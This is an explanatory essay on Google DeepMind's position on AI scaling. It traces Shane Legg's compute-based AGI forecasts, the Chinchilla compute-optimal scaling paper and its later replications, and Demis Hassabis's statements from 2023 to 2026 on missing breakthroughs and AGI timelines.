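# Google DeepMind's position on scaling and new algorithmic breakthroughs

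## The question, and Shane Legg's forecasts from the growth of computing

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 as DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in 2023. Hassabis runs it, and Legg is its Chief AGI Scientist and a co-author of its 2026 report *From AGI to ASI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though Hassabis uses a more demanding definition than Legg does.

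The laboratory's leaders have long argued that AGI needs far more computing power than earlier AI had, and probably some new ideas too. They have never set out this position in one official statement, so a reader has to piece it together from papers, interviews and blog posts. Someone can think more computing power is necessary for AGI without thinking it is sufficient, and can expect new ideas without claiming that a definite number of breakthroughs is still missing.

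### How a model improves

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A language model begins with random parameters and works through text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program measures the model's error, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced it, and makes those changes. Large models train on trillions of tokens. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and what a user types goes into the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time.

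Compute is the amount of arithmetic all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). It rises with the number of tokens and with the size of the model, because a larger model needs more arithmetic for each token. Scaling means improving AI by using more compute, larger models and more data with broadly the same methods.

A better algorithm gets more out of the same compute. If a new training method matches the old performance with a third of the compute, and the lab also buys ten times as much hardware, then its effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain) has grown thirtyfold. This measure works well when the new method does the same job with less compute, but badly when it adds an ability that the old method would have lacked at any feasible size. The argument about breakthroughs is mostly about changes of the second kind.

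### From cheap computing to AGI

Before DeepMind existed, people were already using the growth of computing to predict when human-level AI would arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a careful estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second. He extrapolated the falling price of computers and concluded that machines this powerful would be cheap in the 2020s.

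That date is for hardware. To predict AI from it, Moravec also assumed that AI performance improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. His evidence came from fields such as speech and handwriting recognition. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out a selection problem: many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought processor speed limited progress in them. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, where faster chips would not obviously help. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but maintained that under the conditions of the time computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

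The brain estimate was rough. In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of cortical cells and estimated 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. If computer performance doubled every year, as Moravec then thought it did, that difference alone would shift the date by nearly seven years.

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held the opposite view. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly numbered at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec also noted that by the early 2000s several supercomputers had passed ten trillion operations per second, his 1980s estimate for the whole brain, but no human-level AI followed. He had raised the estimate tenfold by then, and roboticists had no access to those machines,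 but the episode shows that reaching a hardware threshold guarantees little when nobody knows what programs to run.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, generalized the trend in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that each stage of a technology supplies better tools for the next and attracts more resources, so that even the rate of exponential growth rises. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020, and people to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. He called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and thought the software would ultimately come from scanning and copying the brain.

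Legg took the trend from Kurzweil, whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he read around 2001, but gave a different account of where the algorithms would come from. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), he explained that he had expected computing power and the world's stock of data to grow exponentially for at least a few decades. This growth would make algorithms that could use huge quantities of both more valuable, so more people would look for them. Better algorithms would in turn make compute and data more valuable, which would attract more investment. Legg expected this loop to matter in the 2020s, because by then researchers should be able to train a model on significantly more data than a person takes in over a lifetime.

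Moravec argues mainly that cheap hardware removes an obstacle, while Legg argues that it also gives people a reason to find the missing algorithm. Legg's argument is better because it offers a mechanism by which cheaper hardware could lead to that algorithm, which a price chart does not. However, it is more useful for predicting how hard people will search than how long the search will take.

### The forecasts of 2009 and 2011

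Legg was working at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience institute in London, when he published the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* at the end of 2009. In it he plotted the speeds of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and predicted that they would reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020. The fastest machine of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached a little under half that speed, and the American machine Frontier passed the mark in 2022. Legg concluded that a lack of computer power was unlikely to be the obstacle to AGI. "The main question is whether we can find the right algorithms," he wrote. He thought more compute would still help, because researchers could use it to search for those algorithms and because it would make less efficient ones usable.

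Legg's most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, his average was 2028, and he put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the future of AI, objected that with such a narrow range, Legg should explain why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing. He said those he had asked roughly agreed with him, but admitted they were probably a biased sample.

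On 31 December 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming no disaster such as a nuclear war. The mode is the most likely year. The mean, or average, is later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

People usually shorten this to "50% by 2028". The following reconstruction, which is not Legg's own calculation, shows how close that comes. Count the years from 2011, so that the mode is 14 and the mean is 17. If the logarithm of the waiting time has average μ and standard deviation σ, then

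- mode = exp(μ − σ²) = 14
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = 17
- median = exp(μ)

Dividing the mean by the mode gives exp(3σ²/2) = 17/14, so σ is about 0.36 and μ about 2.77. The median is about 16 years, which gives a 50% chance of AGI by about 2027. The chance of AGI by 2028 is about 57%, the share of a standard bell curve below (ln 17 − μ)/σ, or 0.18.

So the slogan is a fair approximation, though it slightly understates the original forecast. Legg's answers also do not all fit one curve. In a written interview earlier in 2011, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The reconstructed log-normal curve gives 2021, 2027 and 2036, so he evidently thought a long delay was more likely than the curve implies.

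In the December 2011 post, Legg also made a prediction with a nearer deadline. He expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. This would be a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, essentially all of it learned rather than programmed, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the deadline, researchers had built separate learned systems for each of the four abilities, including neural networks that recognised images and speech, others that controlled robot hands, and language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2, but nobody had combined them. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could caption images, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It did not process sound and generally needed further training for unfamiliar tasks. From December 2023, Google's Gemini models took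 in sound as well as text and images.

On a generous reading, the components of the predicted system were available on time, but the complete system came about three years late. A laboratory that made a serious effort might have built a crude version in 2019, but the prediction was that such a system would exist, and it did not.

### What Legg said in 2023 and 2025

Legg's forecast shifted once, when he gave even odds of AGI "somewhere around 2030-ish" in *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022). In October 2023, when Patel asked about the 2011 post, Legg again gave a 50% chance by 2028, and added that he would not be surprised if AGI took longer. He used "AGI" to mean a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do.

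Patel also asked whether scale alone would supply what language models lacked. Legg's main example was episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and keep it, as when a person hears a name and remembers it the next day. A model has a context window, which Legg compared to working memory, and weights, which absorb general patterns slowly over training, but it has nothing in between. The brain uses a separate mechanism, the hippocampus, to learn specific facts quickly, because this is a different problem from learning deep regularities slowly. Legg expected the remedy to be "architectural in nature".

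He also thought that models would need search to go truly beyond their training data. His example was Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The program had rated the move as one a human was unlikely to play, but found that it was strong by searching through the moves that could follow.

Legg still saw "relatively clear paths forward" for most of the shortcomings and no major obstacles. He did not say how many breakthroughs were missing. He said scaling had produced models with some real understanding, which had turned the remaining gaps into research problems that people could start work on.

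In December 2025, Legg repeated the forecast in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), this time using the term "minimal AGI". He expected full AGI, which would cover everything human minds can do, including the work of an Einstein or a Mozart, to follow three to six years later. Asked whether larger models would be enough to make AI reliable, Legg said it depended on the fault. More data of the right kind might fix weak visual reasoning. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, would require "algorithmic and architectural changes", perhaps a store for new information and a process that gradually trains it into the underlying model. He had described a similar gap two years earlier.

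Legg's forecast stayed at 50%, but his view may have changed. The reconstructed curve puts 36% of the probability before the end of 2025 and another 21% in the following three years. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the curve therefore gives only about a 33% chance (21 out of the remaining 64) that it arrives by the end of 2028. To stay at 50%, Legg must have either raised his estimate because of progress up to then or rounded generously.

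### Twenty years away, or a fixed date

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this against 95 dated forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They classed 62 of the forecasts as expert, and 21 of those predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. They called this weak evidence of a preference for that range. One proposed explanation is that such a date makes a forecaster's work look relevant, with little risk of being proved wrong during their career.

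Armstrong and Sotala's better-known finding, that experts did no better than laypeople, came from misreading a spreadsheet column that recorded how each forecaster had reached a date. Grace (2016) showed this in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and both authors agreed. The forecasts still clustered in Armstrong's recount, with 36% of them 10 to 25 years ahead. Among AGI researchers, the group Legg belonged to, the share was 54%.

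Legg's forecast sat in the middle of this cluster when he made it. His average date, 2028, was nineteen years away in 2009 and seventeen in 2011. A forecaster who always puts AGI twenty years away has to keep moving the date, but Legg kept his, apart from the loose remark of 2022. It was five years away in 2023 and three in 2025, so he has accepted the risk of being visibly wrong while still in the job.

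That answers the charge that his forecast date keeps moving later. It does not show that he chose the year well, and he may have kept it because he had grown attached to it. His definition of the target is also less firmly fixed than the date. In 2011 Legg called "human level" a rather vague term. The definition he now uses, which sets the bar at what people can typically do, appears in the interviews of 2023 and 2025, and nobody can check whether he had the same bar in mind at the start.

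### Can a trend date an unknown algorithm?

Armstrong and Sotala had a second, deeper objection. They distinguished progress by "grind", steady work that managers can schedule, from progress by insight, which nobody can schedule. They argued that "Moore's law hence AI" forecasts hold only if the forecaster has shown that AGI requires no new insight. Legg cannot argue that it requires none, since he said in 2009 that the algorithms were the main question and in 2023 that the architecture still lacked something.

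Predicting when AGI will arrive requires estimating at least three quantities: how much compute will exist in a given year, how fast algorithms will improve, and how much compute AGI will need with the algorithms available at the time. Only the amount of compute follows a well-documented trend. Moravec used the brain to estimate how much compute AGI needs, but the brain is evidence only of what evolution's design needs, and engineers may find a design that needs much more or much less.

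The best reply on Legg's behalf is that people can sometimes foresee a capability without foreseeing the method. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writing about long-range forecasting in general, has argued that the price of computation in twenty years is probably easier to predict than the chip design behind it, because people are rewarded for the result, whatever the method. Legg's own record fits this pattern. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he guessed that within ten years deep belief networks, slow feature analysis or similar techniques would yield learned generative models powerful enough to play the part of the brain's cortex in an AGI. Those techniques faded, but the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017 and had produced strong generative models of text by the end of the decade. Legg was roughly right about the kind of system but wrong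 about the technique, which is about what one would expect if the incentive to find something was real but the particular discovery was unpredictable.

Armstrong and Sotala noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will settle a major problem, because insight is so hard to foresee. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The arrival of AGI is even harder to predict, because nobody could say which insights it required, whereas mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove. Legg's 2009 point that more compute is a stronger tool for searching for algorithms is a reason to expect those insights sooner, but it doesn't provide a way to work out how much sooner.

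A compute trend can therefore justify a range of dates, and it gave Legg good reason to take the 2020s seriously when few of his colleagues did. But it cannot justify choosing 2028 over 2035, because that choice depends on how long it takes to build a model that keeps learning. For that estimate, Legg has only his judgement as a researcher that the remaining problems are "likely solvable with a number of years of research".

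## The Chinchilla paper of 2022: how to divide a fixed amount of compute

In his forecasts, Legg treated compute as a single quantity that grows from year to year. Anyone who trains a language model also has to decide how to use it, because the same amount can train a large model on a modest amount of text or a smaller one on more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) asked which split gives the lowest error. Researchers usually call this work the Chinchilla paper, after the model the team trained to test its answer.

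### The trade-off, and the answer of 2020

Training a model takes about six floating-point operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, help produce the prediction, and the other four help calculate how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND operations. If C is fixed, doubling the number of parameters halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on.

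The error here is the loss. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, datasets and compute grow. They also estimated that, for a compute budget C, the optimal model size rises as C^0.73 and the optimal amount of text only as C^0.27. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Hoffmann and colleagues restated the estimate as a rule that, with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and trained on 1.8 times as many tokens.

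Developers built their models accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's own Gopher, which Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) described in *Scaling Language Models*, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about the same number of tokens. Hassabis co-authored the Gopher paper and later commented on the Chinchilla manuscript.

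### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data.

- **Training curves.** They took models of fixed sizes and trained each size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they then looked up which run had the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
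- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and, for each, trained models of many sizes that used exactly that much. Plotted against model size, the loss forms a valley: models on one side are too small, and those on the other have read too little. The bottom of the valley moved as C^0.49.
- **A fitted formula.** They fitted one equation for the loss to all the final results and calculated the optimum from it. This gave C^0.46.

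Because C = 6ND, the exponents for model size and text must add up to one, so text should grow as C^0.50, C^0.51 or C^0.54. In each case model and text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should make both roughly three times larger. In a trial at 10^21 FLOPs, the team trained a model of 4.7 billion parameters, about the optimal size under Kaplan's rule, and one of 2.8 billion, about the optimal size under its own rule. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

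### The loss formula and a worked example

The equation is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. Scaling does not reduce E, and it reduces the other two terms ever more slowly.

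To find the best split, replace D with C/6N and set the derivative to zero. The result is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, adding 1% more parameters would reduce the loss as much as adding 1% more text. Solving for N gives a model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which gives the exponent of 0.46.

The methods based on training curves and fixed budgets both imply about 20 tokens per parameter, and this is the rule people remember. Take Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs:

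- D = 20N, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²
- N = √(5.76 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 6.9 × 10^10, or 69 billion parameters
- D ≈ 1.4 trillion tokens

By this rule, Gopher was four times too large for its compute budget and was trained on less than a quarter of the text it should have been. A compute-optimal model of Gopher's size would have needed about 17 times as much compute.

For the same budget, the fitted formula instead gave an optimum of 40 billion parameters, which implies 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

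### The replication of 2024

The discrepancy came from a mistake in the fitting. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the Chinchilla paper's charts, and fitted the same equation to them. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the exponent for model size is 0.51 and the best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter. The optimum for Gopher's budget is 72 billion parameters, in line with the other two methods.

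One of the paper's lead authors confirmed that the DeepMind team's program had averaged the errors over the runs when it should have summed them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The same fault produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals. The team had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would take about 600,000 training runs. The published constants were also rounded, so using them as printed gives an optimum of only about 32 billion parameters for Gopher's budget.

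The replication overturned one of the paper's three estimates, which strengthened the paper's main conclusion. It also showed that the rule becomes less precise at large scale. For training runs of 10^26 FLOPs or more, the refitted formula is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts reported in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those calculated from the listed model designs. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count was more harmful, because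 it made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. The study shows that the rule holds despite the discrepancies in the reported counts, but it does not confirm the rule independently because it relies on DeepMind's original training runs.

The equation itself may also be improvable. *Skaling* (2026) found that, on one collection of runs, a modified formula had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to new model sizes.

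### Why the earlier answer was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the advice to favour size over text came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls how much the training program changes the parameters at each step. Programs usually lower the learning rate gradually, and the loss drops further as they do. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and estimated how a model would do on less text from its loss partway through. At that point the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than it would have been in a run planned to end there. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, these inflated losses distorted the comparison between short and long training.

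The distortion is real, but it explains little of the disagreement. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, recreated Kaplan's experiment and removed the differences one at a time. On one of their two datasets the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Change to the experiment | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
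| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimiser for each model size | 0.50 |

Kaplan's raw figure was 0.88, which he and his colleagues reduced to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. Matching the schedule accounts for 0.03 of the 0.34 gap. In the final step of their analysis, Porian and colleagues did not lower the learning rate at all and still reproduced the Chinchilla result.

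The last layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, which is most of the computation in the smallest models. Leaving this layer out of the count makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which is longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra text to get through it, so the best amount of text came out too high for small models and appeared to grow too slowly with compute.

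Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis by a different method. They applied the Chinchilla formula only to models as small as Kaplan's and, like Kaplan, left out the vocabulary parameters. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Leaving out those parameters is the kind of error that Schaeffer and colleagues found most harmful, because it removes a large share of a small model and almost nothing from a large one.

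Kaplan's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and developers used his rule to plan models more than a hundred times that size. The trend looked regular over the range he measured, but extrapolating it led several companies to waste compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found hints that their own rule could also mislead at larger scales. Their results curve slightly at the largest compute budgets, which suggests that the best models there may be smaller than their rule predicts.

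### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test their prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher. With the constants from the 2024 replication, the formula shows why the two should differ:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
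| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable error came from a shortage of text, which a larger model would not have cured.

The small difference in loss came with a large difference in test results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4%. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Later models score far higher, so these results are now useful only for comparing two models of the same period. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much computation as Gopher to produce each token.

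Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size and amount of training text. It also had a better optimiser (the procedure that turns measured errors into parameter changes), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of data. In small trials, the new optimiser settings alone lowered the loss. Because Chinchilla was trained on more text, its training data was also more likely to include test material, though the team thought this was less of a concern for MMLU and BIG-bench. Some of the improvement therefore came from these changes, but two large runs are too few to show how much. The small trial at 10^21 FLOPs and the later work by Porian and colleagues are better evidence for the rule.

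### Why developers now go far past 20 tokens per parameter

The rule minimises training compute, but using the model also takes compute. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read or produce one token, so a small model that is used heavily can save more compute than its longer training run added.

By the refitted formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter, to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much per token. The savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a service with many users can process.

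*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) added this reasoning to the scaling law and supported it with experiments in which models kept improving at ratios of up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The experiments also showed that the usual way of fitting the Chinchilla formula overstates the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios, so calculations like the one above are too optimistic for very small models.

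Google DeepMind does the same with its Gemma models, which anyone can download and many people run on modest hardware. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 14 trillion training tokens for the 27-billion-parameter version, about 520 per parameter, and 2 trillion for the 1-billion-parameter version, or 2,000 per parameter. These models also learned from a larger model's predictions, so the Chinchilla formula doesn't strictly apply to them, but their developers clearly chose to go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. That choice is consistent with the Chinchilla result, which considers only the compute used in training, because the developers also wanted to reduce the compute needed to run the models.

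### What this adds to the argument about scaling

The Chinchilla rule is an algorithmic improvement. By the refitted formula, a better division of compute between model size and training data could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimated that switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels, on the uncertain assumption that developers had followed each rule in turn. It estimated a much larger gain, a factor of 352, from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer.

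Both gains grow with the amount of compute. Because the value of the idea depends on scale, it is hard to credit progress to only one of them. The value of more compute also depends on the idea. If developers had kept to 300 billion tokens, then by the refitted formula even an infinitely large model could not have brought the loss below 1.95. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with less than three times Chinchilla's compute reaches that loss, and larger runs go lower. The paper thus made further spending on hardware more worthwhile, as one would expect from Legg's account of compute and algorithms reinforcing each other. It also took over 400 training runs to produce, which fits his point that researchers can use compute to search for better methods. However, the new rule made growth depend on the supply of text, because a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 21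 trillion tokens.

The Chinchilla results do not settle whether scaling is enough for AGI. The formula predicts the loss in pretraining, the initial training on text, and leaves out the later stages of training, on which developers now spend more of their compute. Returns also diminish within pretraining, where ten times the compute removes only about a third of the avoidable error. More importantly, nobody knows what loss, if any, would correspond to AGI. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss may conceal sudden changes in ability. A lower loss would also not show whether a system had the episodic memory that Legg found missing.

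## Demis Hassabis on scaling and missing breakthroughs, 2023 to 2026

Interviewers have repeatedly asked Hassabis whether scaling is enough for AGI. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, a much higher bar than Legg's "minimal AGI". He has consistently said that scaling is necessary, but his view on whether it is sufficient has shifted slightly, and his forecasts have changed considerably.

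### From "several" innovations to "one or two"

In May 2023, Hassabis said at a Wall Street Journal event that AGI might arrive in a few years, perhaps within a decade. A month later he told WIRED that Gemini, which his lab was then building, would combine the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with those of language models, so he was already planning to add to the language model as well as enlarge it.

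He was more explicit in February 2024, when he told WIRED that AGI would probably take "several more innovations as well as the maximum scale", and that planning and tool use would not appear just from scaling existing techniques. The same month, he told Dwarkesh Patel that about half of the laboratory's effort went into scaling and half into inventing the next architectures and algorithms. This is the earliest clear statement of a split he has described ever since. He described the need for both scaling and invention as a loose bet and said nobody knew whether scaling would hit a limit.

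In January 2025, Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AI still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. He nevertheless thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

### What he said at the Axios summit

Hassabis's most widely quoted remarks on scaling come from an interview with Mike Allen at Axios's AI+ Summit in San Francisco on 4 December 2025. He said of scaling that "we must push that to the maximum", and that it would at least be "a key component" of the final AGI system and "could be the entirety of the AGI system". He also expected AGI to take one or two more breakthroughs. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of the interview, he meant advances on the level of the transformer.

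Hassabis was certain that reaching AGI requires scaling. He thought scaling alone might be enough, but guessed that it would not be. These views are consistent. For example, someone who gives scaling alone a 30% chance of reaching AGI could hold all three.

Business Insider's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI scaling 'must be pushed to the maximum'* (2025) quoted Hassabis correctly but then paraphrased him inaccurately. It reported him as saying that scaling alone "will likely get the industry to AGI", and that he suspected one or two other breakthroughs would be necessary too. These claims contradict each other. Hassabis had said "could", and changing it to "likely" reverses his best guess, which was that scaling alone would not be enough.

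Later that month he spoke to the mathematician Hannah Fry for Google DeepMind's *The future of intelligence* (2025), an episode of the laboratory's podcast. He again put half the effort on scaling and half on innovation. "My betting is you're going to need both to get to AGI," he said, in words that John D. Cook's blog quotes in *Do we have all we need to get there?*

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said in Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026) that it remained to be seen whether scaling existing ideas would be enough for AGI or whether it needed "one or two more really big, insightful innovations". If pushed, he would choose the second. He was sure that large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as Gemini, would be part of the final system. For him, the only open question was whether they were "a key component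 or the only component".

### The missing abilities

Hassabis has named at least seven abilities that current systems lack or have only in part.

Reasoning means working through a problem in steps. Hierarchical planning means dividing a distant goal into smaller goals, and those into actions. Hassabis gives the example of a person who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. He says current systems can plan over short periods but not over years.

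Long-term memory and continual learning are closely related. Hassabis calls today's long context windows "a bit brute force", because they store everything while the brain keeps what is important. Continual learning would go further by changing the model itself. He told Kantrowitz that nobody had solved this. DeepMind's AlphaZero programs learned by playing, but games are far simpler than the real world. He has suggested copying the way the brain replays the day's memories during sleep and works some of them into what it already knows. Legg had described much the same gap in 2023.

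A world model is a system's internal model of how an environment behaves, which it can use to predict the results of its actions. Hassabis sees the beginnings of one in Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo, which has roughly learned how liquids and objects move. He thinks world models are essential for long-term planning and for robots. In February 2026, the laboratory's Genie 3 could generate worlds that a person could explore, but they stayed coherent for only about a minute.

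Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean the absence of what he calls "jagged intelligence". In February 2026 he complained that systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in elementary maths, Mathrubhumi reported from New Delhi. The last ability is original invention. AlphaGo played Go better than any human, but Hassabis asks whether a system could have invented Go.

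Hassabis's list of missing abilities has changed. In January 2025 it included reasoning without qualification. A year later he asked for "better long-term reasoning and planning", and continual learning had moved to the top of the list. In that year, the main laboratories had greatly improved reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before they answer. This progress shortened his list, but he did not lower his count of missing breakthroughs, and he does not appear to count reasoning models as one of them. At Davos he named "thinking", along with pre-training and post-training, as an area where known techniques still had plenty of room to improve.

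This is defensible, because "one or two" refers to ideas, and a single idea could supply several of the listed abilities. A good idea about memory might also supply continual learning, and a good world model might improve both planning and consistency. But Hassabis has not said which abilities he expects to share a solution, so "one or two" is an impression of how much is left rather than a count anyone could check.

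### How his forecasts moved

His forecast did not simply get shorter from year to year:

| Date | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
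| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis gave the February figure in his speech at the India AI Impact Summit, which CEOInterviews' *Demis Hassabis on AGI* quotes. He gave the April figure in an interview with the podcast 20VC, *Demis Hassabis: Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026). When asked there whether his estimate had changed, he said "Not really", and recalled that he and Legg had expected AGI to take about twenty years from 2010.

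The May forecast is often dated to June. Hassabis gave it at Stanford in the week of Google's developer conference, and the university published McDowell's transcript (2026) on 18 June. The Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) reported the forecast as "three to five years" in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), about the same range counted from mid-2026.

Hassabis gave the October forecast in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. "It's soon," he said (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). News reports presented this as his most urgent forecast yet. It is the shortest wait he has forecast, but the dates fall inside the window he gave in January 2025. His predicted dates had moved several years later before returning to that window.

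Some of this movement may only reflect imprecise wording. At Davos he said he was on the same timeline as a year earlier, when he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, but in the same session he spoke of "five to 10 years". If the chance of AGI by 2030 is 50%, five years is the middle of the range, not its start. But imprecise wording can't explain why the range he gave in January 2026 begins more than a year after the October range ends, so he must have changed his mind during the year.

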